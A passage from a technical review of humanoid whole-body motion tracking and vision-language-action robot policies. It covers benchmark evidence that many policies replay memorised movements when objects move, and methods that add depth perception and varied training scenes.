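Removing the history hurt performance the most, but doubling it brought no clear benefit. A teacher with privileged information also helped little, perhaps because these policies trained on a flat floor, so there was no terrain information to pass on. Stiffer joint settings made little difference to accuracy but raised the peak torque in the upper body by 41 per cent, so engineers who choose settings by tracking error alone could miss a change that makes the arms hit harder. The researchers repeated the comparisons with a second training run and found similar trends.

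Even under the standard policy, with no pushes or obstacles, the robot's base was on average 20 centimetres from its position in the clip, though this average varied widely between motions. One reason is that the policy receives the speed at which it should cross the floor but not its position. According to Liao and colleagues, GMT, an early general tracker, similarly trades accuracy for robustness by following relative speed instead of the exact path. A safety margin measured from the recorded path has to allow for this drift.

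### Something else has to choose the motion

A general tracker can perform a wide range of movements, but it doesn't select the one that suits the room. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman demonstrated this by placing a 1.5-kilogram box between the hands of a crouching robot and playing a lifting motion. The robot stood up with the box. The policy received no information about the box, so if the box had been half a metre to the side, the robot would have made the same motion and lifted nothing.

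The tracker also follows errors in the reference. *OmniTrack* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) found that it tries to reproduce the floating and floor penetration that retargeting leaves in a clip, and loses its balance. In the paper's method, a first policy with full access to the simulator's data acts out each clip, and the recorded motion of the simulated body is used to train the real robot's policy. This removed these errors while moving the joints by only about 2 centimetres on average. The same process can correct commands while the robot is running. But it checks the motion against the simulated world, so a table that is missing from the simulator would not change the corrected motion.

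In SONIC, the reference can come from a person wearing a virtual-reality headset, a video, a written instruction or a piece of music. A separate planning model turns a controller's commands for speed, direction and style into short stretches of motion, which it can update every tenth of a second. The planner receives the robot's recent poses and the user's command, but no map of the room. The robot will therefore follow the instruction "kick left foot" even if a child is in front of it, unless the person giving the instruction notices the child. Luo and colleagues list the lack of a formal treatment of safety as a limitation.

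Other systems divide the work in a similar way. In *SP-HLM* (2026), one model predicts a few key poses, another fills in the full-body motion, and a general tracker follows it. Some newer systems, such as *PGMT* (2026), add perception to the tracker itself.

SONIC also tests a setup in which a vision-language-action model chooses the motion from camera images and an instruction. The robot had to walk to a table from different starting positions and pick up an object, with the table's height varying between 61 and 76 centimetres. It succeeded in 75 per cent of trials with a carrot and 95 per cent with a scrub, with at most 20 trials for each. The tracker received no new information about the table, so the adaptation came from the model that chose the motion. If that model had chosen the wrong motion for the scene, the tracker would have followed it just as closely.

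## Robots with cameras that still repeat memorised movements

A vision-language-action model, such as the one that chose motions for SONIC, is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It is built on a pretrained image-and-text model. Unlike a blind tracker, it receives images of the table and the objects on it. But tests on simulated robot arms show that many such policies reach for the spot where an object stood in training, even when the camera shows the object somewhere else.

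### Learning from demonstrations

To train such a policy, a person first steers the arm through each task many times. At every step, the recording stores the camera image, the state of the arm, the instruction and the action the person chose. The policy then learns to predict the person's actions, usually several at a time. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a policy of this kind, which can be written as

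â(t), …, â(t+H−1) = π(o(t), s(t), l)

where o is the image, s is the arm's state, l is the instruction and H is the number of actions in the block. Researchers call the block an action chunk.

The simplest training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded actions. This causes trouble when demonstrations differ. If half of them pass a box on the left and half pass it on the right, the prediction with the smallest average error runs straight into the box. Many current models therefore use flow matching. Training mixes the recorded actions A with random noise ε,

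A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

for a random τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, A − ε. When the robot is running, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps until it has a usable chunk. Different noise can lead to the left path or the right one.

Both methods are forms of behavioural cloning, so the policy gets no experience of what happens when its own hand closes on empty air.

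### Several actions for each look

The arm usually carries out part or all of a chunk of predicted actions before the policy receives a new image. The policy in *FAVR* (2026) predicts 50 actions at a time. It executes 10 of them between images on one benchmark and all 50 on another. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used open model, executes all eight actions of each chunk in a test that *PAIR* (2026) describes. At 20 actions a second, a common rate for simulated arms, 10 actions last half a second and 50 last two and a half seconds.

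Chunks compensate for slow networks and make movements smoother, but they delay the robot's reactions. If someone moves a cup just after the policy receives an image, the hand keeps heading for the cup's old position until the chunk ends. This delay does not explain the failures described below, because in those tests the objects are already in their new positions when the trial begins, and the first image shows them there.

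### Why a memorised path works on LIBERO

Researchers mostly compare these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, contain ten tasks each. Each task has 50 demonstrations, and the usual test runs 50 trials per task, or 2,000 in total.

The test tasks are almost the same as the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe a task by its instruction l, its visual setting W, its objects O, their starting positions R and its success condition G. Between training and testing,

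l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G

and only R changes, by amounts too small to notice by eye.

Suppose a bottle 5 centimetres wide stands within 1 centimetre of the same spot in every trial, and the gripper opens to 8 centimetres. If the gripper always goes to the average spot, it has 1.5 centimetres to spare on each side, so it picks up the bottle every time. Reading the bottle's exact position from the image would improve the predicted actions by a centimetre at most, so training does little to teach the policy to do this. If someone then moves the bottle by 20 centimetres, the gripper follows the memorised path and misses it.

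### What happens when the objects move

LIBERO-PRO changes one aspect of a LIBERO task at a time. It can alter the objects' colour, texture or size, move the objects, reword the instruction, set a different task, or change the background and lighting. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5. All three had already been trained for LIBERO, where models of this kind score above 90 per cent.

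Success rates fell sharply when the objects moved or the task changed. With moved objects, OpenVLA and π0 failed every trial on the Goal suite, while π0.5 had a success rate of 0.38. In a separate test, the researchers moved the target object progressively further from its usual place. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 continued to have some success until about 0.4. The better results for π0.5 suggest that it uses the object's position to some extent. Zhou and colleagues credit its larger architecture and more varied training data, although they did not test either explanation separately.

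The paper also describes what the arm did in individual trials. When a tin of alphabet soup replaced the salad dressing, the arm picked up the soup. When there was no bottle, it closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood. It also picked up the dressing when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". These examples show memorisation more directly than a success rate does, but the paper does not report how often each behaviour occurred.

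### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change: camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of the objects. Some models' success rates fell from about 95 per cent to below 30. UniVLA went from 95.2 to 4.3 per cent with a different camera position, and π0 went from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent with a different starting pose. Some of the camera changes were large, up to twice the normal distance or 75 degrees around the scene.

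UniVLA's fall in success when the camera moved shows that it depends on the image, since a policy that simply played back a stored movement would be unaffected. Fei and colleagues confirmed this by blacking out every camera, which cut success to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still scored between 43 and 67 per cent. Most likely, these policies recognise a familiar picture and produce the movement that went with it, while the wrist camera helps with the last few centimetres.

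The layout tests support the same conclusion. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely affected five of the models, so they had learned to ignore clutter. Moving the target object reduced their performance much more.

Fei and colleagues tested whether the models use the instruction, first by leaving it blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it had with the instruction, and got much worse only on the Long suite. They then kept the scene but asked for a different object, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object. In LIBERO, the picture alone often identifies the task, so a policy can predict the demonstrated movements without reading the text.

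The claim in the paper's summary that models tend to ignore instructions completely does not hold for all ten models. OpenVLA's score fell from 76.5 to 26.8 per cent when the wording changed, so the text must have some influence on it. However, a model can respond to wording without understanding it.

Training on more varied scenes helped with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from altered scenes, which raised its overall score from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Its score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with changed cameras, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with changed starting poses. The same system generated the training and test scenes, so the gain shows that the policy can learn these kinds of variation but is weaker evidence that it can handle others. In tests with 2,000 trials per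 combination, pairs of changes reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict.

### Scores in late 2026

By October 2026 the best scores on LIBERO-Plus were much higher, even for policies trained only on ordinary LIBERO tasks. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ABot-M0 that succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 LIBERO trials (96.75 per cent) and, without further training, in 8,027 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants (80.03 per cent). Shi and colleagues report 77.3 per cent for a policy that reuses stored computations from earlier successes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reprints a result of 84.6 per cent for π0.5.

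The table compares success rates, in per cent, by type of change. The columns for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 come from Fei and colleagues.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | ABot-M0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 56.4 | 13.8 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9 | 6.0 | 60.8 | 76.6 |
| Wording | 79.5 | 58.8 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 85.0 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Background | 93.3 | 81.4 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
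| Image noise | 75.8 | 79.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 68.9 | 79.1 | 86.0 |
| All variants | 69.6 | 53.6 | 80.0 | 84.6 |

Results improved most for the starting pose, the weakest point in 2025. Ma and colleagues ran each variant only once, so their figures don't show whether the robot would succeed again in the same scene.

An overall score of 80 per cent is also a poor measure of memorisation, because most of the variants don't require a new movement. The correct path for the hand stays the same when the camera, wording, lighting, background or image noise changes. These five categories make up 6,955 of the 10,030 variants, and ABot-M0 succeeded in 84.5 per cent of them. It succeeded in 69.9 per cent of the other 3,075, which change the layout or the starting pose. Some of these only add clutter, which also leaves the correct path unchanged.

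LIBERO-PRO's position test is harder because it swaps objects, as *Harness VLA* (2026) explains. Another object now stands in the familiar spot, so the memorised movement picks up the wrong thing. Newer scores on LIBERO-PRO show how much this matters:

| Policy | Reworded instruction | Restyled objects | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 20.8 | 0.75 |
| HABILIS Brain 0 | 93.00 | 71.85 | 18.05 | 21.45 |
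| PEAR, a reasoning model | 73.3 | 60.2 | 57.5 | 57.4 |

The figures for HABILIS come from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026). Its policy had extra training on the standard LIBERO tasks but evidently did not learn to follow swapped objects. The other two rows come from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which averages Zhou and colleagues' original results for π0.5 over the four suites.

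A policy that always replayed the familiar movement might score 95 per cent on the first two columns and zero on the others, for an average of 47.5. The averages for π0.5 and HABILIS are only slightly higher, at 53.3 and 51.1. For the same reason, an average cannot show whether a new method has reduced memorisation. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) raised π0's average over five kinds of change from 36.0 to 40.5 per cent, but the gain could come from better handling of moved objects or of new colours.

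π0.5's score of 0.75 per cent on new tasks may understate its ability. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, point out that this score depends on which instruction the test software gives the policy. They cite an independent test that used the instruction stored with the changed task. π0.5 averaged 26 per cent in that test, still far below its score on familiar tasks.

Tang and colleagues' model scored 74.4 per cent on ordinary LIBERO and only about 17 points lower on each of the two hardest tests. It is a general reasoning model with 27 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator without demonstrations. Before each move it receives new images, reasons in text and chooses the next position for the hand. The researchers suggest that the drop is small because the model reasons rather than imitates. However, it differs from π0.5 in the underlying model, the training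 method and the way of acting, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. It is also less reliable than π0.5 on familiar tasks, where π0.5 scores 96.9 per cent.

Singh and Kanjilal kept demonstrations but varied them far more. Their software takes a recorded movement of the hand and carries it along with the object:

new hand pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old hand pose

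If a bottle is 20 centimetres further left, the software shifts the part of the recording that grasps it by the same amount, and if the bottle is turned, the software turns the grasp with it. It then joins the parts with connecting movements, runs the result in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds. This produced 132,610 training trajectories, almost all with the objects in new places. A separate vision network also gives the policy a list of the objects and their positions.

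The resulting policy, RageVLA, averaged 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO. With swapped positions, it scored 0.53 on Spatial, 0.51 on the long tasks and 0.94 on Object. No earlier vision-language-action model on the benchmark's public leaderboard had passed 0.20 on any of these three. On Goal, it did not beat π0.5's 0.38. These are a company's own results from one training run, but they fit the explanation that earlier policies failed because their training examples lacked variety. Making the part of the network that chooses actions about three times larger added only 0.01 to the overall score.

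### Telling memorisation from other failures

If a policy succeeds less often after an object moves, it may be repeating a memorised movement. It may also have used the camera images but misjudged where the object was, or the arm may not have been able to reach the new position. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

One useful measurement is where the hand closes. If an object moves from p to p′ along a line and the hand closes at h, then

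α = (h − p) / (p′ − p)

is the share of the displacement that the hand followed. Suppose the bottle moves 20 centimetres. A hand that closes 2 centimetres from the old spot gives α = 0.1, which points to a memorised path. One that closes 17 centimetres along gives α = 0.85, so the policy used the new position but located the bottle poorly. If α is close to 1 and the bottle slips out, the problem lies in the grasp. Zhou and colleagues report that the hand moved towards the original spot even after small displacements, which fits a low α, though they give no such measurement. Removing the object is a still simpler control, because there is then nothing to misjudge, and a hand that grasps at the old spot anyway must be following something else.

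To rule out impossible positions, researchers need to show that some controller can complete the task from the same start. Singh and Kanjilal note that the official test does not filter out starts where objects collide, so a few trials may be unfair. But their policy succeeded in 94 per cent of the swapped-position trials on the Object suite, so at least that many were possible, and the arm's reach cannot be the main reason earlier models scored 0.20 or less on that suite. On the long tasks, their policy succeeded in only 51 per cent of trials, which shows that only about half were definitely possible.

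They also tested whether their own policy uses the positions it receives. In 200 trials on LIBERO's original layouts, they shuffled the positions in the object list but left the camera images correct. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, whereas a policy replaying a memorised path would not have been affected. When they instead moved the target object by 28 centimetres, the policy still succeeded in 86.5% of trials. The vision network's median error on held-out scenes was under 3 millimetres, so poor localisation probably didn't cause most of the remaining failures.

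Another test changes the instruction but keeps the scene fixed, to check whether the policy switches tasks. The policy has already seen the scene, so a displaced object cannot explain a failure to switch. The policy may still fail because it never learned the required movement, so the best version of this test uses only skills the policy has already shown.

### The same question on real robots

Tsagkas and colleagues ran such a test on an SO-101, a small, inexpensive robot arm. In one of their four scenarios, the policies learned from 16 demonstrations of rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 centimetres, with the objects in varied positions. The researchers then asked the policies to swap the skills and objects, such as by rotating the banana. In each trial, they gave one point each for touching the right object, performing the right skill and completing the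 task.

The table shows the average share of the available points, in per cent, over 48 trials with familiar pairings and 48 with reversed ones.

| Policy | Familiar pairing | Reversed pairing |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.8 | 38.2 |
| OTTER | 93.8 | 30.6 |
| w²VLA | 95.1 | 91.7 |

All three policies went to the correct object. But in most of the reversed trials, π0.5 and OTTER, another vision-language-action model, performed the skill paired with that object in training. When told to rotate the banana, they moved it back. Poor localisation does not explain these failures, since both policies reached the right object. w²VLA, the researchers' own design, succeeded, so the arm could do what the instruction asked.

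In the training data, the object alone determines the skill, so a policy can predict every demonstration without using the word "rotate". The w²VLA design makes this shortcut harder by passing the object's location and the skill's name to the action network separately. Training also hides the detailed image features half the time. Without that masking, w²VLA's score on the reversed pairings in one scenario fell from 94.4 to 58.3 per cent. The test is deliberately small, and π0.5 might do better if the training data showed many skills on each object.

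The separation made w²VLA sensitive to changes in camera position. On LIBERO-Plus, its success rate fell from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent when the camera moved, even though the simulator gave it the objects' exact outlines. The model receives the location as a position in the image, and the movement it learned for that position is correct only when the camera is where it was during training.

Tang and colleagues trained their reasoning model only in simulation, then tested it on a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials of picking up objects and lining up blocks, while the same model without robot training succeeded in none. Since the model had no recordings from this robot, it could not have memorised the scenes. But even on the fastest chip the researchers tried, it reasons for about 4 seconds before a typical move, and it gets no new image until the arm has stopped. It can therefore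 adjust if someone shifts a block between moves, but not if a hand reaches in while the arm is moving.

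## Training whole-body motion to respond to what the robot sees

A depth camera makes a whole-body policy more responsive only if the obstacle shows up in its readings, varies in training independently of the clip and the clock, and changes which action earns the most reward. One formula covers all of this. If o is the sensor reading, a is the action and R is the reward, the sensor is worth

V = E[max over a of E(R | a, o)] − max over a of E(R | a)

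The first term is the average reward of a policy that picks the best action for each reading, and the second is the reward of the best single action. In the earlier example of the sideways step, V is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. V drops to zero if the policy can't tell from the reading which side the table is on, if the table never changes sides, or if hitting it doesn't reduce the reward. When the policy also receives a reference motion, both terms are calculated for a given reference, so V is also zero if each clip has one box that is always in the same place.

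Simulated characters met these conditions in 2018. In the DeepMimic experiments, Peng and colleagues gave some policies a height map of irregular terrain and trained the characters to run across it while imitating a motion clip. The simulator supplied the map, so the policies didn't have to handle camera noise, delays or blind spots. A real robot has to get the same information from its own sensors, sometimes while vaulting over an obstacle.

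### Recording the obstacle with the movement

Large motion-capture collections rarely include the objects that the performers climbed or vaulted. For *Deep Whole-body Parkour*, Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore captured expert performers crossing real obstacles, scanned the obstacles with a tablet's laser scanner, and aligned each scan with the recorded motion. They then fitted the motion to a G1 robot, corrected some poses by hand, and cut the laboratory's walls and ceiling out of the scan. This process paired each reference motion with a three-dimensional model of its obstacle. The team used four motions (a dive roll, a climb on the knees, a rolling vault and a jump that ends in a sit) and three terrains (a wooden box, a barrier made of two road ramps, and flat ground).

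The policy receives a depth image, in which each pixel holds the distance to the nearest surface in that direction. The simulator produces this image by sending out a ray for each pixel and finding the first surface it hits. Thousands of robots train in the same simulated space, so the simulator has to stop each robot's rays from hitting neighbouring robots. Sorting the surfaces by robot in advance made this ten times faster.

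Simulated depth images lack the errors found in real ones. A real stereo camera produces false readings from reflections and motion blur, and it leaves holes where it can't measure distance. Zhuang and colleagues make the two kinds of image look much alike by adding random noise and patches of false readings to the simulated images, and by filling the holes in the real images before they reach the policy.

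The policy also receives the last eight steps of body readings and the next second of the reference motion, in ten frames, but not its position in the room. The reward, however, includes a term for how far the robot's pelvis is from its position in the clip, and training trials start up to 15 centimetres off in each horizontal direction. With the 0.3-metre tolerance that SuperMimic uses, a 15-centimetre error reduces such a term from 1 to exp(−0.25), or 0.78. To recover the lost 0.22, the policy has to estimate its position, and the depth image serves largely as a position sensor because it shows the obstacle, whose place relative to the clip never changes.

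The researchers compared this policy with a blind one trained in the style of BeyondMimic. They tested each policy from the exact starting point and from points spread over a 50-centimetre square around it. The table shows the average distance, in metres, between the robot's tracked body parts and their positions in the clip.

| Motion | Blind, exact start | Depth, exact start | Blind, shifted start | Depth, shifted start |
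|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dive roll | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Kneel climb | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Roll vault | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Jump and sit | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

When the robot started in the exact position, the depth image made a clear difference only to the jump. When the start was shifted, it reduced the error by 27 to 46 per cent. Adding depth changed the error measured relative to the robot's pelvis by no more than 2 millimetres. The depth image therefore changed where the robot performed the movement but hardly affected the movement itself, as one would expect if the policy uses the image to find the robot's position.

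An average error doesn't show how many robots fell. Zhuang and colleagues say that starting about 40 centimetres off makes the vault and the kneel climb fail unless the robot corrects its approach, but they report no success rates for the blind policy. They mapped the success rate of the policy with depth over a 1.2-metre square of starting points, and it was 100 per cent almost everywhere, dropping only at the edges. The square has 16 times the area of the one used in training, so the policy seems to have learned to correct for offsets well beyond those it trained on. These results don't conflict with those from Wang and colleagues' box tests, because the shifts there were larger, reaching 2 metres.

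The policy also worked on a real G1, indoors and outdoors. The operator walked the robot to an approximate starting point in front of the obstacle, then triggered the motion. The paper doesn't give a success rate for these runs.

### Ignoring an object is not avoiding it

Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar objects would confuse the policy. They added a wide object, a long platform or a wall to the simulated scene, and ran 100 robots in each version from the exact starting point. They wanted the reference motion to remain possible, so they chose objects that would obstruct it as little as possible. The success rate did not fall. The average position errors, again in metres, were less reassuring:

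| Added object | Kneel climb | Roll vault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Wide object | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Long platform | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Wall | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The researchers explain that the platform changes the physics of the movement because the robot touches it. The wide object caused the largest error in the kneel climb, but they attribute this to the policy losing its ability to locate itself. Relative to the pelvis, the error rose only from 3.9 to 4.1 centimetres. The robot climbed in good form, but on average almost half a metre from its position in the clip. A trial could evidently count as a success despite this displacement, which in a crowded room could be enough for the robot to hit a bystander.

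The test has no blind policy for comparison. Objects that the robot never touches cannot affect a blind policy, so a camera can make a robot less predictable when such objects are present. The paper concludes that depth makes the policy robust to distractors, but these figures only show that the policy usually finishes its motion despite them.

These tests provide even less evidence about avoidance. When the path is clear, the robot should carry on despite a new object, so a policy that ignored the object would get a perfect score. To test avoidance, the researchers would have to block the path, leave a way round, and count the collisions. This policy would probably not take the detour, because its reward favours the recorded path and its training never required it to leave that path for an unexpected object.

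The policy doesn't choose its motion either. A hand-written switch selects the reference, the operator triggers it, and a walking controller takes over when the clip ends. The policy can lengthen or shorten its steps on the way to the box, but it can't decide to wait or walk around it. If a child were sitting on the box, the operator would have to prevent the vault.

### A teacher with privileged information

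Zhuang and colleagues trained their policy directly on depth images. This becomes difficult with more skills and harder obstacles, because rendering images slows the simulator and a policy that begins with random weights rarely completes a climb by chance. Most newer systems therefore use the teacher-student method, as some blind walking policies do. In these systems, the teacher's privileged information can include an exact height map and the robot's position, while the student has only what the real robot's sensors provide.

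If x is the teacher's input and o is the student's, the student minimises

L = E‖student(o) − teacher(x)‖²

In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher computes what it would have done at every step. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations its own errors lead to. If it only watched the teacher perform, it would never learn to recover from its mistakes, because the teacher doesn't make them. DAgger also makes it harder for the student to rely on copying the previous action, a shortcut that affects ordinary behavioural cloning.

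The student cannot use information that its sensors don't provide. The function that makes L smallest is

student(o) = E[teacher(x) | o]

which is the teacher's average action over all the situations that look the same to the student. Suppose that a low box and a high box are equally likely and that the camera cannot yet distinguish them. If the teacher would bend the knee to 0.4 radians for the low box and 0.8 for the high one, the student learns 0.6, which suits neither. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour*, describe a similar difficulty on a real G1. Their depth camera has a short range and a narrow view, so a fast-running robot sometimes has to commit itself before it has a good view of the obstacle.

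They also found that imitation alone teaches the student to be too timid. Pulling the body onto a high box takes a burst of torque that lasts only a few steps. If a climb takes 133 steps and the student's action falls short by 0.2 during five of them, the average squared error is 0.0015, the same as for a harmless error of 0.04 at every step. The loss treats these students as equally good, but one of them may never get onto the box. Wu and colleagues therefore combine imitation with reinforcement learning:

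L = λ_RL × L_RL + λ_D × L_D, with λ_RL + λ_D = 1

Here L_D is the DAgger loss and L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss. Training starts with imitation alone. The weight λ_D then falls steadily to 0.1 over almost half of the training. It stays at 0.1 because students trained with reinforcement learning alone after that point often became jittery. The table shows percentage success rates in simulation when the robot approached at 1 metre per second.

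| Student's training | 58 cm box | 76 cm box | 94 cm box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16 | 3 | 12 |
| Imitation and a simple reward for staying up and progressing | 100 | 90 | 96 |
| Imitation and the full tracking reward | 99 | 95 | 100 |

On the 76-centimetre box, the student trained by imitation alone placed its hands correctly but then stalled during the pull-up. Adding a simple reward for staying up and moving on fixed most of these failures, so the student mainly needed a signal that distinguished success from failure. Each figure comes from 500 trials, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

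### Where the scenes come from

Scanning a laboratory obstacle for every motion is slow, so researchers have found other ways to get varied training scenes.

Allshire, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control*, present VideoMimic, a system that extracts both the movement and the scene from ordinary phone videos. Software estimates the person's pose in each frame and reconstructs the surroundings as a cloud of points. A small staircase nearby and a large one far away can look the same in video from a single moving camera, so the software uses typical human body size to set the scale. It then turns the points into a solid surface for the simulator. The team processed 123 videos of people climbing stairs, stepping onto blocks, and sitting down on or getting up from furniture.

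Training has four stages. The policy first learns to track motion-capture clips without scenery, then motions from video on their reconstructed terrain, using a height map. Next, a student policy learns the same behaviour without receiving the target joint angles, and reinforcement learning then improves it further. The finished policy receives only its body readings, a direction from a joystick and an 11-by-11 height map with points 10 centimetres apart. It climbs or sits depending on the shape of the surroundings and the operator's direction. The map extends only 50 centimetres from the torso, which leaves the robot half a second to respond at a walking speed of 1 metre per second.

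Wu and colleagues instead start from a few clips of parkour skills, most of them only seconds long, and fit a box to each by hand, which takes minutes. A technique from video games called motion matching then joins walking and running to each skill. It describes every frame by numbers such as the positions and speeds of the feet and the path over the next second, and continues from the frame whose numbers are closest to the current ones:

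i* = argmin ‖x̂ − xᵢ‖²

Here x̂ describes the current pose and the desired path, and xᵢ describes frame i of the collection. When the robot should begin a vault, the search covers only the last steps of the approach in the vaulting clip. This way, a few seconds of recorded vaulting yield many approaches that differ in distance, speed and leading leg.

The researchers varied the length of the approach so that the student couldn't learn to jump after a fixed time or number of steps. They also varied each box's width and angle, and changed its other dimensions by up to 5 centimetres. The student receives only body readings, a depth image and a commanded speed and direction, with no reference motion, phase or position. To earn its reward, it has to use the depth image to decide when to jump.

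Several comparisons show how much this variety matters. When the training data included only the shortest and longest approaches, success on the 76-centimetre box at 1 metre per second fell from 95 to 62 per cent. When the walking clips and skill clips weren't joined, the policy almost never got over that box and often only walked up to it, because its training had included neither the transition nor walking with an obstacle in view. A policy trained with rewards for speed and no human motion crossed the 36-centimetre box every time but never the 58-centimetre one, even though it received exact terrain heights. Human reference motions are therefore still useful for teaching the movement, as long as the finished policy doesn't have to follow one on a fixed schedule.

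*PGMT* does without matching pairs of motion and terrain. A general tracker first learns ordinary motion-capture clips on flat ground. The simulator then places it on slopes, stairs, boxes and rough ground, with clips chosen independently of the terrain except for a rule that excludes plainly impossible combinations. Copying a flat-ground walk exactly would make the robot trip on a staircase, so the reward forgives some error in the legs:

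counted error = max(0, error − allowance)

The allowance grows with the difficulty of the terrain. If an ankle is 12 centimetres above its position in the clip and the allowance is 10, only 2 centimetres count as tracking error. The arms and torso still have to follow the clip closely. New reward terms penalise stumbling and slipping, which gives the policy an incentive to use the allowance. The tracking rewards of blind policies lack this combination of allowance and incentive, although here it applies only to how the legs respond to the ground.

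Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, generate both the rooms and the motions. HALO, their system at Apple, learned from about 300 hours of simulated episodes in 1,000 computer-generated living rooms, offices and bedrooms. On the robot, a vision-language model breaks a request such as "sit down" into steps. About three times a second, a second model uses a colour image and the current step to produce a five-second plan for the whole body. A tracker follows the plan at 50 steps a second, using a depth image so that the robot makes contact with the chair or table where it actually stands. The tracker was first trained to imitate several teacher policies, one for each family of skills, and then refined through reinforcement learning with depth images.

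### Results in unfamiliar places

All four systems ran on a real G1 without further training there, but the published evidence differs a great deal:

| System | Source of the scenes | Sensor | Results on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allshire and colleagues | 123 phone videos | Laser scanner, giving a 1-metre height map | Stairs, slopes, chairs and benches; no success rates |
| Wu and colleagues | Boxes fitted to clips by hand | Depth camera | 37 successes in 46 trials on five tasks |
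| *PGMT* | Terrain generated separately from the motions | Laser scanner, giving a 2-metre height map | New staircases, vegetation and boxes up to 37 cm high; no success rates |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,000 generated rooms | Colour camera and depth camera | 91 per cent of 360 trials in six new places |

Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence of the four. Their robot attempted six tasks ten times in each of six places that nobody had scanned or used in training. Its success rates ranged from 85 per cent for sitting on a chair to 100 per cent for crouching under a table. Six places are a small sample, though, and the 60 trials of each task are not independent, because each set of ten used the same furniture. The robot was less reliable at sequences of tasks. It crouched under a table and then sat on a chair in 6 of 10 trials, and it completed a three-part sequence that ended with pushing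 a box in 5 of 10. In three of the five failures, it finished the crouch with its head turned away from the box and never brought the box into view.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the robot climbed the 58-centimetre box in all 10 trials but the 125-centimetre wall in only 4 of 8. They excluded failures from overheating and overcurrent, which occurred about once in five wall climbs, so the robot would fail at the wall more often in ordinary use. They also moved several obstacles by about half a metre during a run, and the robot adjusted its approach and finished. Among these studies, this is the most direct demonstration of a robot responding to a changed scene, though the paper doesn't report how often it worked.

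### How much of the improvement comes from seeing

A policy with a camera may do better than a blind one simply because its training was more varied. *PGMT* includes a comparison that can check this. In 9,600 simulated trials on mixed terrain, the tracker trained only on flat ground stayed on course for the full 30 seconds in 40.0 per cent, and the complete system did so in 87.8 per cent. A third version, which had the same terrain training as the complete system but with its height map replaced by zeros, reached 86.5 per cent. The height map therefore accounts for 1.3 of the 47.8 points gained. A version that read the map in a simplified way scored 85.2 per cent, slightly worse than the one without a map.

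Most of the gap between the flat-ground tracker and the full system comes from training on uneven ground with a more forgiving reward, although the paper presents it as evidence for perception. Blind policies can already cross gentle terrain by feel, so the map helps most where a bad step is hard to correct. At the highest difficulty, the full system completed 83.3 per cent of trials, compared with 78.9 per cent without the map. On the hardest stairs, it completed 78.1 per cent, compared with 65 to 70 per cent for the altered versions. With 192 trials on those stairs, each rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

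In simulation, removing depth from HALO's tracker reduced success at sitting from 84 to 74 per cent. The planning model could still find the chair with its colour camera, so the drop measures how much depth helps the tracker adjust the final contact. The number of training rooms had a larger effect. With the amount of motion held constant, success rose from 43 per cent with one room to 64 with 10, 81 with 100 and 84 with 1,000.

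Hu and colleagues also describe shortcuts like those of the robot arms that ignored their instructions. When they trained the planning model's image network along with the rest of the model, the model began to rely on the image alone, because a chair in view usually meant that the instruction was to sit. Replacing the image with a black frame in 30 per cent of the training samples made the model use the instruction again. The retrained network also recognised only people who looked like the single human figure in the training scenes, until the team added more varied figures. They made these observations while trying out the robot and didn't measure them systematically.

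### People, glass and obstacles that fit no motion

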